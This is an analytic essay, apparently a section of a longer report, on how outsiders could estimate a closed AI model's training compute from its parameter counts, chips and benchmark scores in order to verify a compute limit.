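A rival with a good estimate of a closed model's size, from memorised texts or a leak, still lacks most of what it needs to apply the 6ND rule. The rule uses active parameters, but memorisation tests measure total parameters. The rule also uses the number of training tokens, which is hard to infer from the finished model. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data add further compute without making the model larger.

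### Active and total parameters

The ratio of total to active parameters varies a great deal among open MoE models. The last column gives the compute for each trillion training tokens, which depends only on the active count:

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Ratio | FLOP per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 | 39 | 3.6 | 2.3e23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 2.2e23 |
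| GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 19 | 2.4e23 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 49 | 21 | 2.9e23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | 23 | 3.1e22 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 | 1.9e23 |

Mixtral has about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, yet it takes slightly more compute to train on each token. Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 4 have almost the same total size, but Mistral's model takes one and a half times as much compute per token. A rival who had worked out that a closed model has 1 trillion parameters could use the ratio of active to total parameters from any of these rows. Mixtral's ratio would give about 280 billion active parameters and Kimi K2's would give 32 billion, so the compute estimate could vary almost ninefold before the rival guessed a token count.

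Recent large open models have ratios of total to active parameters in a narrower range, from about 18 to 31, but closed models may differ. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply a ratio of only about 6. Forum users who estimate the size of frontier models disagree about what developers do now. Some expect a ratio of about 8. They argue that server memory limits the total, and that within this limit a developer with plenty of compute gets a better model by making more of the parameters active. In their view, Chinese developers choose high ratios because they lack the compute to train more active parameters. Others expect closed models to have ratios of 20 or more, like open ones. For a given total, assuming a ratio of 20 instead of 8 cuts the compute estimate by a factor of 2.5. A model's speed and price depend partly on its active parameter count, but too loosely to show which ratio is right.

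A rival has relatively good evidence about the size of Claude Opus 4.6, because two memorisation methods both support a minimum of about 400 billion total parameters. If the model has the same ratio of active to total parameters as Kimi K2, that minimum corresponds to only 13 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 8e23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the hypothetical 1e26 limit. Anthropic almost certainly used far more compute than this, but a rival can't establish that from the evidence about size.

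### Why size doesn't give the token count

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. They trained over 400 models and concluded that a developer should increase both in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, which was trained on 300 billion tokens using about the same compute. Training at the best ratio is called compute-optimal training.

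If every developer followed this rule, size alone would give the training compute. Substituting D = 20N into the 6ND rule gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

A model with 100 billion active parameters would have 2 trillion training tokens and take 1.2e24 FLOP.

But the Chinchilla rule minimises only the cost of training. A developer that expects many customers also cares about the cost of serving, which is about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token. It can save on serving by training a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, a practice called overtraining. By one rough forum estimate, using ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter doubles the compute needed to reach a given capability. A developer could then build two equally capable dense models:

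| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 645 billion | 13 trillion | 5e25 FLOP |
| Overtrained | 290 billion | 58 trillion | 1e26 FLOP |

The smaller, overtrained model saves about 710 billion FLOP on every token it serves, so it recovers its extra training compute after about 70 trillion tokens. A rival who could measure only size would suspect the larger model, although the smaller one took twice the compute to train. Under a training limit of 7e25 FLOP, only the smaller model would be in breach.

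Published figures show how far developers have moved from the rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. Meta trained both Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which is about 37 per parameter for the larger model and about 1,900 for the smaller. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter.

Not all of this is overtraining, because the best ratio isn't always 20. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to about 40 at the scale of its largest model. Experiments with MoE models suggest that the best ratio is about three times higher when a model uses one in eight of its parameters, and about six times higher when it uses one in thirty. Multiplying these figures gives 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter, which could be optimal for a large MoE model. A rival who applied the original Chinchilla rule to such a model would underestimate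 its training compute by a factor of 6 to 12, even if the developer had not overtrained it.

Suppose a closed model has exactly 100 billion active parameters, and a training limit is set at 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6e24 FLOP, which is within the limit, but 60 trillion would take 3.6e25, more than three times the limit. The model reaches the limit at 16.7 trillion tokens. The developer would have complied if it used as much text as DeepSeek did for V3, but 25% more text would have put it over the limit.

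The supply of text doesn't rule out the high end of this range. By one forum estimate, a developer could have up to 200 trillion different tokens. Repeated passes over the same text also count towards D.

Even open weights and disclosed chip-hours may not reveal the token count. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and said training took 2.1 million H100-hours, but not how many tokens it used. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the 6ND rule implies about 100 trillion tokens for 16-bit arithmetic and 200 trillion for 8-bit. Both figures assume that all the hours went into pretraining, so any hours spent on reinforcement learning would lower them.

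### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than pretraining because the model first has to generate the attempts it learns from. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, for a total of 8, compared with 6 in pretraining. A developer can continue reinforcement learning for as long as it has useful tasks, without changing the model's size, width or depth.

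Post-training compute used to be too small to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training until around September 2024. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, and increasing reinforcement learning began to improve results at least as much as increasing pretraining by the same factor. The estimated compute for the main stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning is about 18% of that for V3's pretraining.

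GPT-5 is the best-known example of the change. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but it probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that newer post-training methods cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training would match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. The saving varies by benchmark, and the estimate is based on limited data.

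OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because it lacked the time, the experimental compute and the training tasks. Each attempt takes longer and costs more with a larger model, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so a rival who judged training compute by ability would probably have concluded, wrongly, that GPT-5 used more.

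The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If a limit applied to all training in a year, GPT-5 could have been the larger breach.

Epoch AI can't tell from outside how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. In a separate estimate, it assumed that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining, and arrived at a median total of about 5e25 FLOP. The range is wide partly because reinforcement learning compute was growing so fast. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months.

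The same range makes the model with 100 billion active parameters even harder to judge:

| Pretraining tokens | Pretraining only | With 10% more | With 200% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 6e24 | 6.6e24 | 1.8e25 |
| 60 trillion | 3.6e25 | 4.0e25 | 1.1e26 |

The highest total is 16 times the lowest, even though the rival knows the active parameter count exactly. With 10 trillion tokens, the developer complies with the 1e25 limit only if reinforcement learning added less than about 67% to the pretraining compute. An outsider can see that a model reasons before answering, but not how many attempts that training took.

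### Synthetic data

The parties might also disagree about what compute to count when a model is trained on synthetic data. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of the small model's training text.

Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters generates all 10 trillion training tokens for the model with 100 billion. Pretraining the smaller model takes 6e24 FLOP. Generating the text takes 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion, or 8e24 FLOP, for a total of 1.4e25. If the developer trained the teacher on 15 trillion tokens, including that run raises the total to 5e25. The model is therefore within the 1e25 limit under the first rule but exceeds it under the other two.

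A rival usually can't tell whether a model was trained with a teacher model. Amodei said that Anthropic had not trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model, and Epoch AI quotes him beside its compute estimate. Without such a statement, outsiders might find a model's style or mistakes suspiciously similar to another's, but they couldn't work out the number of tokens from that.

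### Counting chips instead

The alternative is to start from the hardware, as Epoch AI did for ImageGPT:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of their chips' peak speed, according to Epoch AI. Someone who knows the type and number of chips and the duration of a run can therefore estimate its compute fairly well without knowing the number of parameters or training tokens. The estimate covers reinforcement learning if the duration includes it, although the percentage of peak speed may be different for that stage.

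The forum estimate of roughly 1e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, based on 300 megawatts of chips, uses this method. The 300 megawatts, equivalent to 200,000 H100s, come from a guess that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing power in late 2025 and could spare 15% to 30% of it for one run. The estimate also assumes 8-bit arithmetic and a three-month run. Half as many chips running for two months in 16-bit arithmetic would give only 2e26 FLOP.

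None of these inputs comes from Mythos itself, so the forum estimate would be the same if Anthropic had trained a much smaller model and used the remaining chips to serve customers. The estimate also gives about the same figure for the model OpenAI was training at the time, because it assumes that OpenAI had similar computing power.

Forum users' estimates of Mythos's size can't confirm the calculation either. The users derive them partly from the same compute figure, so using them as evidence of the compute would be circular.

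Forecasts based on chip counts can diverge widely. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written a few months after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You estimated that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. He thought OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that tying up around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible". He didn't expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. If the forum estimate for Mythos is right, Anthropic did one at least a year earlier. The release of Mythos has not shown whether You's forecast or the forum's is closer.

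Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely. Epoch AI estimates 6.4e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. A forum calculation that assumes 100,000 H100s running for three months gives 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 6e26 in 8-bit, about five to nine times as much. The illustrative $200 million of pretraining would pay for about 1.4e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI treats as the industry norm. All of these figures exceed the median estimate for GPT-5, so they support the claim that GPT-4.5 used more compute, but it could have used anywhere from 1.3 to 12 times as much.

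Better knowledge of rivals' chips would help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of how much compute five leading developers have. A developer's total compute limits what it could have trained, but for large companies this limit is too high to be useful. If all 500,000 GPUs in You's estimate were H100s, a year of use at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would be enough for about 60 training runs of 1e26 FLOP each.

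To estimate one model's training compute from a company's total, a rival also has to know how the company divides that total. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending. It drew on evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. OpenAI and Anthropic may divide their compute differently, and either could change the split for a particular model without outsiders noticing.

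### How confident Epoch AI is in its estimates

Epoch AI assigns one of three confidence grades to the figures in its database. Each corresponds to a 90% interval, from the estimate divided by a factor to the estimate multiplied by it. For an estimate of 5e25 FLOP, the intervals are:

| Grade | Factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 1.7e25 to 1.5e26 |
| Likely | 10 | 5e24 to 5e26 |
| Speculative | 31 | 1.6e24 to 1.6e27 |

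An estimate can be Confident even if the developer hasn't disclosed utilisation, because the usual range of 30–50% adds little error. Further gaps lower the grade. MedBERT's developers disclosed that they trained the small medical model on one V100 chip for a week, but not the precision of the arithmetic. The missing precision alone could change the estimate by a factor of four, so it might only be Likely. Speculative estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for figures that the developer kept secret, such as the hardware and training time. Epoch AI's example is GPT-4, whose compute it estimates from second-hand reports.

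The grade covers parameters, training tokens and compute together and reflects the least certain of the three, so a model's compute can be better known than its grade suggests. Before using one of these figures in an accusation, a rival would have to look up how Epoch AI obtained it.

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Its list contains 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all closed. Nine of their estimates are low-precision and ten are speculative. xAI's Grok-3 was also closed, but its estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP is high-precision because xAI and Elon Musk had said a good deal about the hardware and training time.

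A compute estimate can rest on little evidence, as Epoch AI's entry for Claude Opus 4 shows. Epoch gives 1.5e26 FLOP, which would put the model over a limit of 1e26, but it bases this mainly on an estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the likelihood that Anthropic used more compute for a larger, later model. Its stated range is 5e25 to 2e26, so Opus 4 could easily have been under the limit.

Ranges for other closed models are as wide or wider. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, a 100-fold range, for the video model Sora Turbo. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

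Epoch AI does not appear to have published a training-compute estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. No title in its list of work from January to late May mentions one. In September, it still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Its researchers had predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, but outsiders cannot check the prediction because they have no reliable compute figure for either model.

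## Estimating training compute from benchmark scores

A rival can also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Models trained with more compute usually score higher, and anyone with API access can run the tests. The rival doesn't need to know the model's size, training tokens or chips. Epoch AI used this method for its GPT-4.5 estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP and for many of its other low-precision estimates.

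### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI estimates a model's unknown training compute by imputation, which means filling in a missing value from related known ones. It first collects other models for which it knows both the training compute and the benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it plots score against the logarithm of compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens as scores approach the maximum. The estimate is the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score.

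For an invented benchmark, the curve might give

log₁₀(C) = 24 + ln(s / (1 − s)) / 0.8

where C is training compute and s is the share of correct answers. A score of 75% then corresponds to 2.4e25 FLOP and a score of 80% to 5.4e25, so five points slightly more than double the estimate. Between 90% and 95%, five points multiply it by almost nine. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore of little use.

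The 0.8 in the formula is realistic. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and found a value of 0.79 for MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. For the larger models of major developers it was 0.47, so the same difference in score implies an even larger difference in compute. Denain (2025) reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rise by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute above 1e24 FLOP. At that rate, a difference of four points is enough to double the compute estimate.

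A single benchmark can be misleading, so Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks. It also tries to fit the curves to models about as efficient as the unknown one. To estimate compute for the leading models of 2024, it fit the curves only to models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family, since the closed models were probably at least that efficient.

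For example, Anthropic didn't disclose the figures needed to calculate the training compute of Claude 3 Opus (released in March 2024) directly, so Epoch AI imputed 1.6e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores and graded the estimate low-precision. Epoch also says the model is known to have used a similar amount of compute to GPT-4, which it estimates at 2.1e25 FLOP from reported hardware and training time. The two estimates are close, although the GPT-4 one relies on second-hand information.

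Epoch AI imputed 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei has said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 3.6e25 FLOP would cost about $50 million, so the imputed figure is plausible but towards the high end of what he described.

Epoch AI imputed the training compute of 11 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a comparison of Chinese and other developers that used data from January 2025. It kept these estimates out of its main database because they were more speculative than most of the others. Including them in the comparison did not noticeably change the result. Errors in individual estimates matter less for a trend across dozens of models than for an accusation about a single model.

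To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the missing figures. In the last three rows, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once:

| Model removed | True compute | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
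| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for the error of 1.1 to 5.0. That is fairly good for a method that needs only test scores, but the average comes from just seven estimates. The estimates for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B would have led to false allegations, because they put both models over the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP when both were actually under it. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, the only MoE model in the test.

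### Why a compliant model can look like a breach

The curve shows the scores that the reference models achieved with their compute. A newer model trained with the same compute scores higher because of algorithmic progress, so estimating its compute from the curve gives too high a figure.

Suppose an agreement limits training to 1e26 FLOP, and a developer trains a model on half that amount, 5e25 FLOP. A rival estimates the model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of reference models that are two years older. If progress cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3 each year, the new model performs like an older one trained with nine times the compute, so the rival estimates 4.5e26 FLOP. If the factor is 16 a year, the estimate is 256 times the true figure, or 1.3e28 FLOP. In both cases the developer has kept to the agreement but appears to have exceeded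 the limit by a factor of at least four.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b shows the effect over a longer period. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, calculates from this comparison that progress has been 2 to 5 times a year, which compounds to between 32 and about 3,000 times over five years.

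A rival can correct for progress if it knows the rate, but the same score implies very different amounts of compute at different rates. Suppose a two-year-old curve gives an estimate of 9e26 FLOP. If progress is 2 times a year, the true figure would be 2.25e26, more than twice the 1e26 limit. At 3 times a year, it would be exactly at the limit, and at 16 times a year it would be only 3.5e24, about a thirtieth of the limit.

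Some open-weight developers still publish their token counts, so a rival could reduce the error by basing its curve on models only six months old. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold each year, the estimate would be about 2.4 times too high. But this assumes that the closed developer's methods are no better than those of its open competitors, and a leading company probably has methods it hasn't published.

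Epoch AI declined to impute the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google had released it later than the other models, so its scores would probably have made its compute look higher than it was. Epoch AI did publish an imputed figure for GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month.

### How fast training methods improve

The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute required for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of about 2 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses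 that range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. It measures how much capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, each family trained with a single method, and then calculates how much progress at the frontier is not explained by compute. Its central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama families. The first two suggest a factor of 4 or 5 a year, while Llama 3.1 suggests 20, and the researchers don't know why it differs.

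*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave a much higher figure the same month. It was written by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. For a level of capability that some model has reached, it tracks the least compute any later model has used to match it. The median fall in compute across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold, though the weights are subjective. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One reader commented that the figures were reasonable as a measure of benchmark scores but too high as a measure of progress. Newer models have had more reasoning training, and their developers may have tuned them more closely to the tests.

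Estimates from 2026 haven't converged. In his February article, Ho raised his best guess to 10 times a year, counting post-training as well as pretraining, and joked that it might depend on what he had had for breakfast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, cites a rate of 3.2 based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, after allowing for cheaper hardware. It treats this as agreeing with the 2024 result. The whole set looks like this:

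| Estimate | Times per year | Range | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 2 to 6 | 9 |
| Prices of open models (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 36 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | 100 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | not given | 256 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | not given | 3,600 |

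The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining up to 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. MIRI's estimate also covers post-training and follows the most efficient new model at each level, so it includes gains from distillation and any tuning to the tests. A rival assessing a current product needs a rate that includes post-training, but there is little public data for calculating one.

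Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 compute levels to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and training tokens. Leading developers have already made both changes and can't repeat them. The gains also grew with compute, from 6.3 times at 1e15 FLOP to 26 times at 3e16. But the experiments stopped at about 1e18, a hundred-millionth of the invented limit, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the recent improvement.

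Algorithmic progress also weakens a FLOP limit, even if nobody cheats. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of 3- to 60-fold progress a year, argues that governments would have to lower their thresholds once dangerous models could be trained below them. Each reduction would leave a rival with fewer recent, compliant models for fitting its curve.

### Records and individual models

MIRI's rates describe how little compute a developer needs to match a score that someone else has already reached. A rival would probably be more likely to suspect a large training run if a model set a new record. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which would make a record score much better evidence of such a run.

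That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, the top model in their data. They put its compute at 4e27 FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's figure, using estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would explain about 60% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, instead of more than all of it. But Epoch AI derived its figure from benchmark scores, so using it to study the effect of compute on scores would be circular. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any LifeArchitect.ai figures, compute remained the main factor.

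The dispute over GPT-4.5 also shows that a rival relying only on benchmark scores could wrongly clear a model if its developer got little performance from a very large training run. With a limit of 1e26, the imputed estimate of 6.4e25 would have put GPT-4.5 under the limit, while the forum calculations based on chips, at 3e26 or 6e26, would have put it well over.

Knowing the exact average rate of progress wouldn't be enough to determine a particular model's training compute, because models vary so much in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer after allowing for release date. Those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, a model at the 90th percentile would appear to have been trained with about six times its actual compute. The sample includes many small models,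 which may vary more than flagships do.

### Distillation from an unreleased model

Distillation creates the opposite problem. A developer could secretly train a model with 1e27 FLOP, ten times the limit, and never release it. The developer could then use that model to write training text for a smaller one, train the smaller one with 3e25 FLOP, and sell it. The smaller model's own training would be well within the limit, but much of its ability would come from the 1e27 FLOP run.

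DistilBERT, an early distilled model, shows how much distillation can reduce training compute. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. BERT was small by current standards, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much distillation reduces their training compute now.

To a rival, the released model would look small and cheap to run but unusually good at reasoning. A compliant developer with excellent methods might release the same kind of model. Imputation would overestimate the released model's training compute, but the suspicion that someone had broken the limit would be correct. If accused, the released model's developer could publish the smaller model's genuine training records and deny everything.

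Comparing two models' answers is enough to detect some distillation. Li asks both models the same 400 obscure questions. He calculates how often they give the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions both get wrong without refusing, and calls this hallucination similarity. Two models can agree on a correct answer because it is true, but there is usually no reason for independently trained models to give the same false founding year.

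Li sorts the results as follows:

| Same wrong answer | Likely relationship |
|---|---|
| 30% or more | The same underlying model |
| 10% to 30% | A shared ancestor, continued training or distillation |
| Under 10% | Separate training |

The test does well on one case that outsiders can check. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, and the two models gave the same wrong answer to 8 of the 9 questions they both missed. The median similarity between models from different companies is zero.

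Li's strongest result across companies is for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which is 36% to 50% similar to GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max. He takes this as a sign that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs. GPT-5 and Grok-4 also exceed the top threshold, with a similarity of 38%, but that is only 8 matching answers out of 21. Among about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, a few could score this high by chance, and Li doesn't treat this one as proof. Llama 3.1 70B seems to have been the teacher of a surprising number of models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li thinks the most likely reason is that many developers used it to generate synthetic data in 2024.

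The test can't detect the breach described above, because a rival can't query a teacher it has no access to. Other methods that Li cites have similar requirements, including one that needs the student's parameters and API access to the teacher.

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Those cases are easier to investigate because the accuser owns the alleged teacher model and can search its own records for accounts that sent huge numbers of systematic prompts. If a developer distils its own secret model, only that developer has the records.

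A rival could still save the released model's answers and compare them with those of any larger model the developer releases later. If the larger model turned out to be the teacher and to have exceeded the limit, the saved answers would help show that it already existed when the smaller model was released. This method fails if the developer keeps the teacher private, as a careful cheater would.

### Longer reasoning and familiar questions

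Reasoning before answering can greatly raise a model's scores without adding to its training compute, because the reasoning happens when the model is used. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores can give figures that are too high for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. On the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, o1-mini at its high reasoning setting scores 2.16 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. A curve fitted to models that don't reason would assign o1-mini more training compute than GPT-4.5, over 6.4e25 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini took less than 1e25 FLOP, given its small size, which would make the estimate at least six times too high. Some of o1-mini's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which counts as training, but outsiders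 can't separate that effect from the effect of reasoning at inference time.

Epoch AI doesn't impute compute for reasoning models, and Mertens and colleagues left ten of them out of their main analysis. But nearly every model a rival would want to check today can reason. A rival can switch off a model's reasoning where the API allows it and compare its scores with those of older models. This removes the extra computation during use, but the model keeps whatever it learned in reasoning training.

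Scores also rise when the training data contains the test questions or close imitations of them. At a rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer that gained 8 points on GPQA Diamond this way would seem to have used 4.6 times as much compute as it did. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because benchmark questions circulate widely on the web.

Using several benchmarks reduces the problem if only one or two scores are inflated, but helps less if a developer has concentrated on a whole field. Mertens and colleagues found that the efficiency gap between a developer's models was 41-fold on MMLU-Pro and 186-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems, and they suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their general level predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so a rival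 who estimated their compute from coding scores would overestimate it.

### When a high score is evidence

A high score is more informative about training compute when compared with scores from the same developer's earlier models. If a company has always had better data or methods than its competitors, its older models benefited too, so the advantage largely cancels out. A sudden jump above the company's own trend still needs explaining.

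Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the best score on its combined index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, four points more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain equals between three and four months of progress at the usual rate, so it isn't surprising in itself. On the older scale of Ho and colleagues, ten times as much training compute corresponds to about eight months of progress at the frontier. A company that suddenly moved eight months ahead of its trend might have used ten times its previous compute, or it might have made an important discovery.

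Discoveries can speed up progress. Ho and colleagues calculate that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers had begun to release reasoning models. But when they searched for the point where the pace changed, they found that it had nearly doubled from about April 2024, several months before those models appeared. When they ran the same search on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. At that false-alarm rate, if one developer in twenty broke a limit and the method detected every breach, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

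The rival therefore has to test the other explanations for a jump:

| Explanation | What the rival should find |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The lead shrinks when all models get the same number of tokens |
| Training on benchmark material | The lead disappears on new questions |
| Better methods or data | Reasoning improves much more than recall of obscure facts |
| Distillation from a larger model | The same pattern as for better methods |
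| A larger training run | The lead is broad and remains with reasoning off |

Longer reasoning and benchmark training are the first explanations to check, because a rival can check for both with ordinary API access. Both are common, so it should expect to find at least one. Better methods are harder to rule out. They become a much more likely explanation if competitors soon achieve the same jump within the limit, but the rival may not be able to wait for that evidence.

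The best evidence for a larger run is that factual recall jumps along with the other scores, since new methods have done little to help models store more facts. Lower speed and a higher price would add a little support. A larger run isn't necessarily a breach, because a developer that had been training at 1e25 FLOP could use nine times as much and stay under 1e26. The rival therefore also needs a reasonable estimate of how much compute the developer was using before.

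Comparing the new model with the most efficient models known, rather than with average ones, would prevent many false accusations. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate roughly the highest scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. If the limit were 1e26 FLOP, a score above the boundary for that level would mean that the developer had either exceeded the limit or become more efficient than almost everyone whose compute is public. However, a developer with ordinary methods could far exceed the limit before its scores crossed the boundary.

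## Measuring a rival's capabilities directly

If an agreement limits capability instead of compute, a rival can check compliance by testing the model and comparing the result with the limit. It doesn't have to know whether a high score came from a larger training run or better methods. The same tests show how far ahead a competitor is, which a developer may want to know even without an agreement.

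### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The combined index on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its basic form, it assumes that a model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, will score

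s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with D = 155 and a = 0.2, a model at 150 would score 27% and a model at 160 would score 73%.

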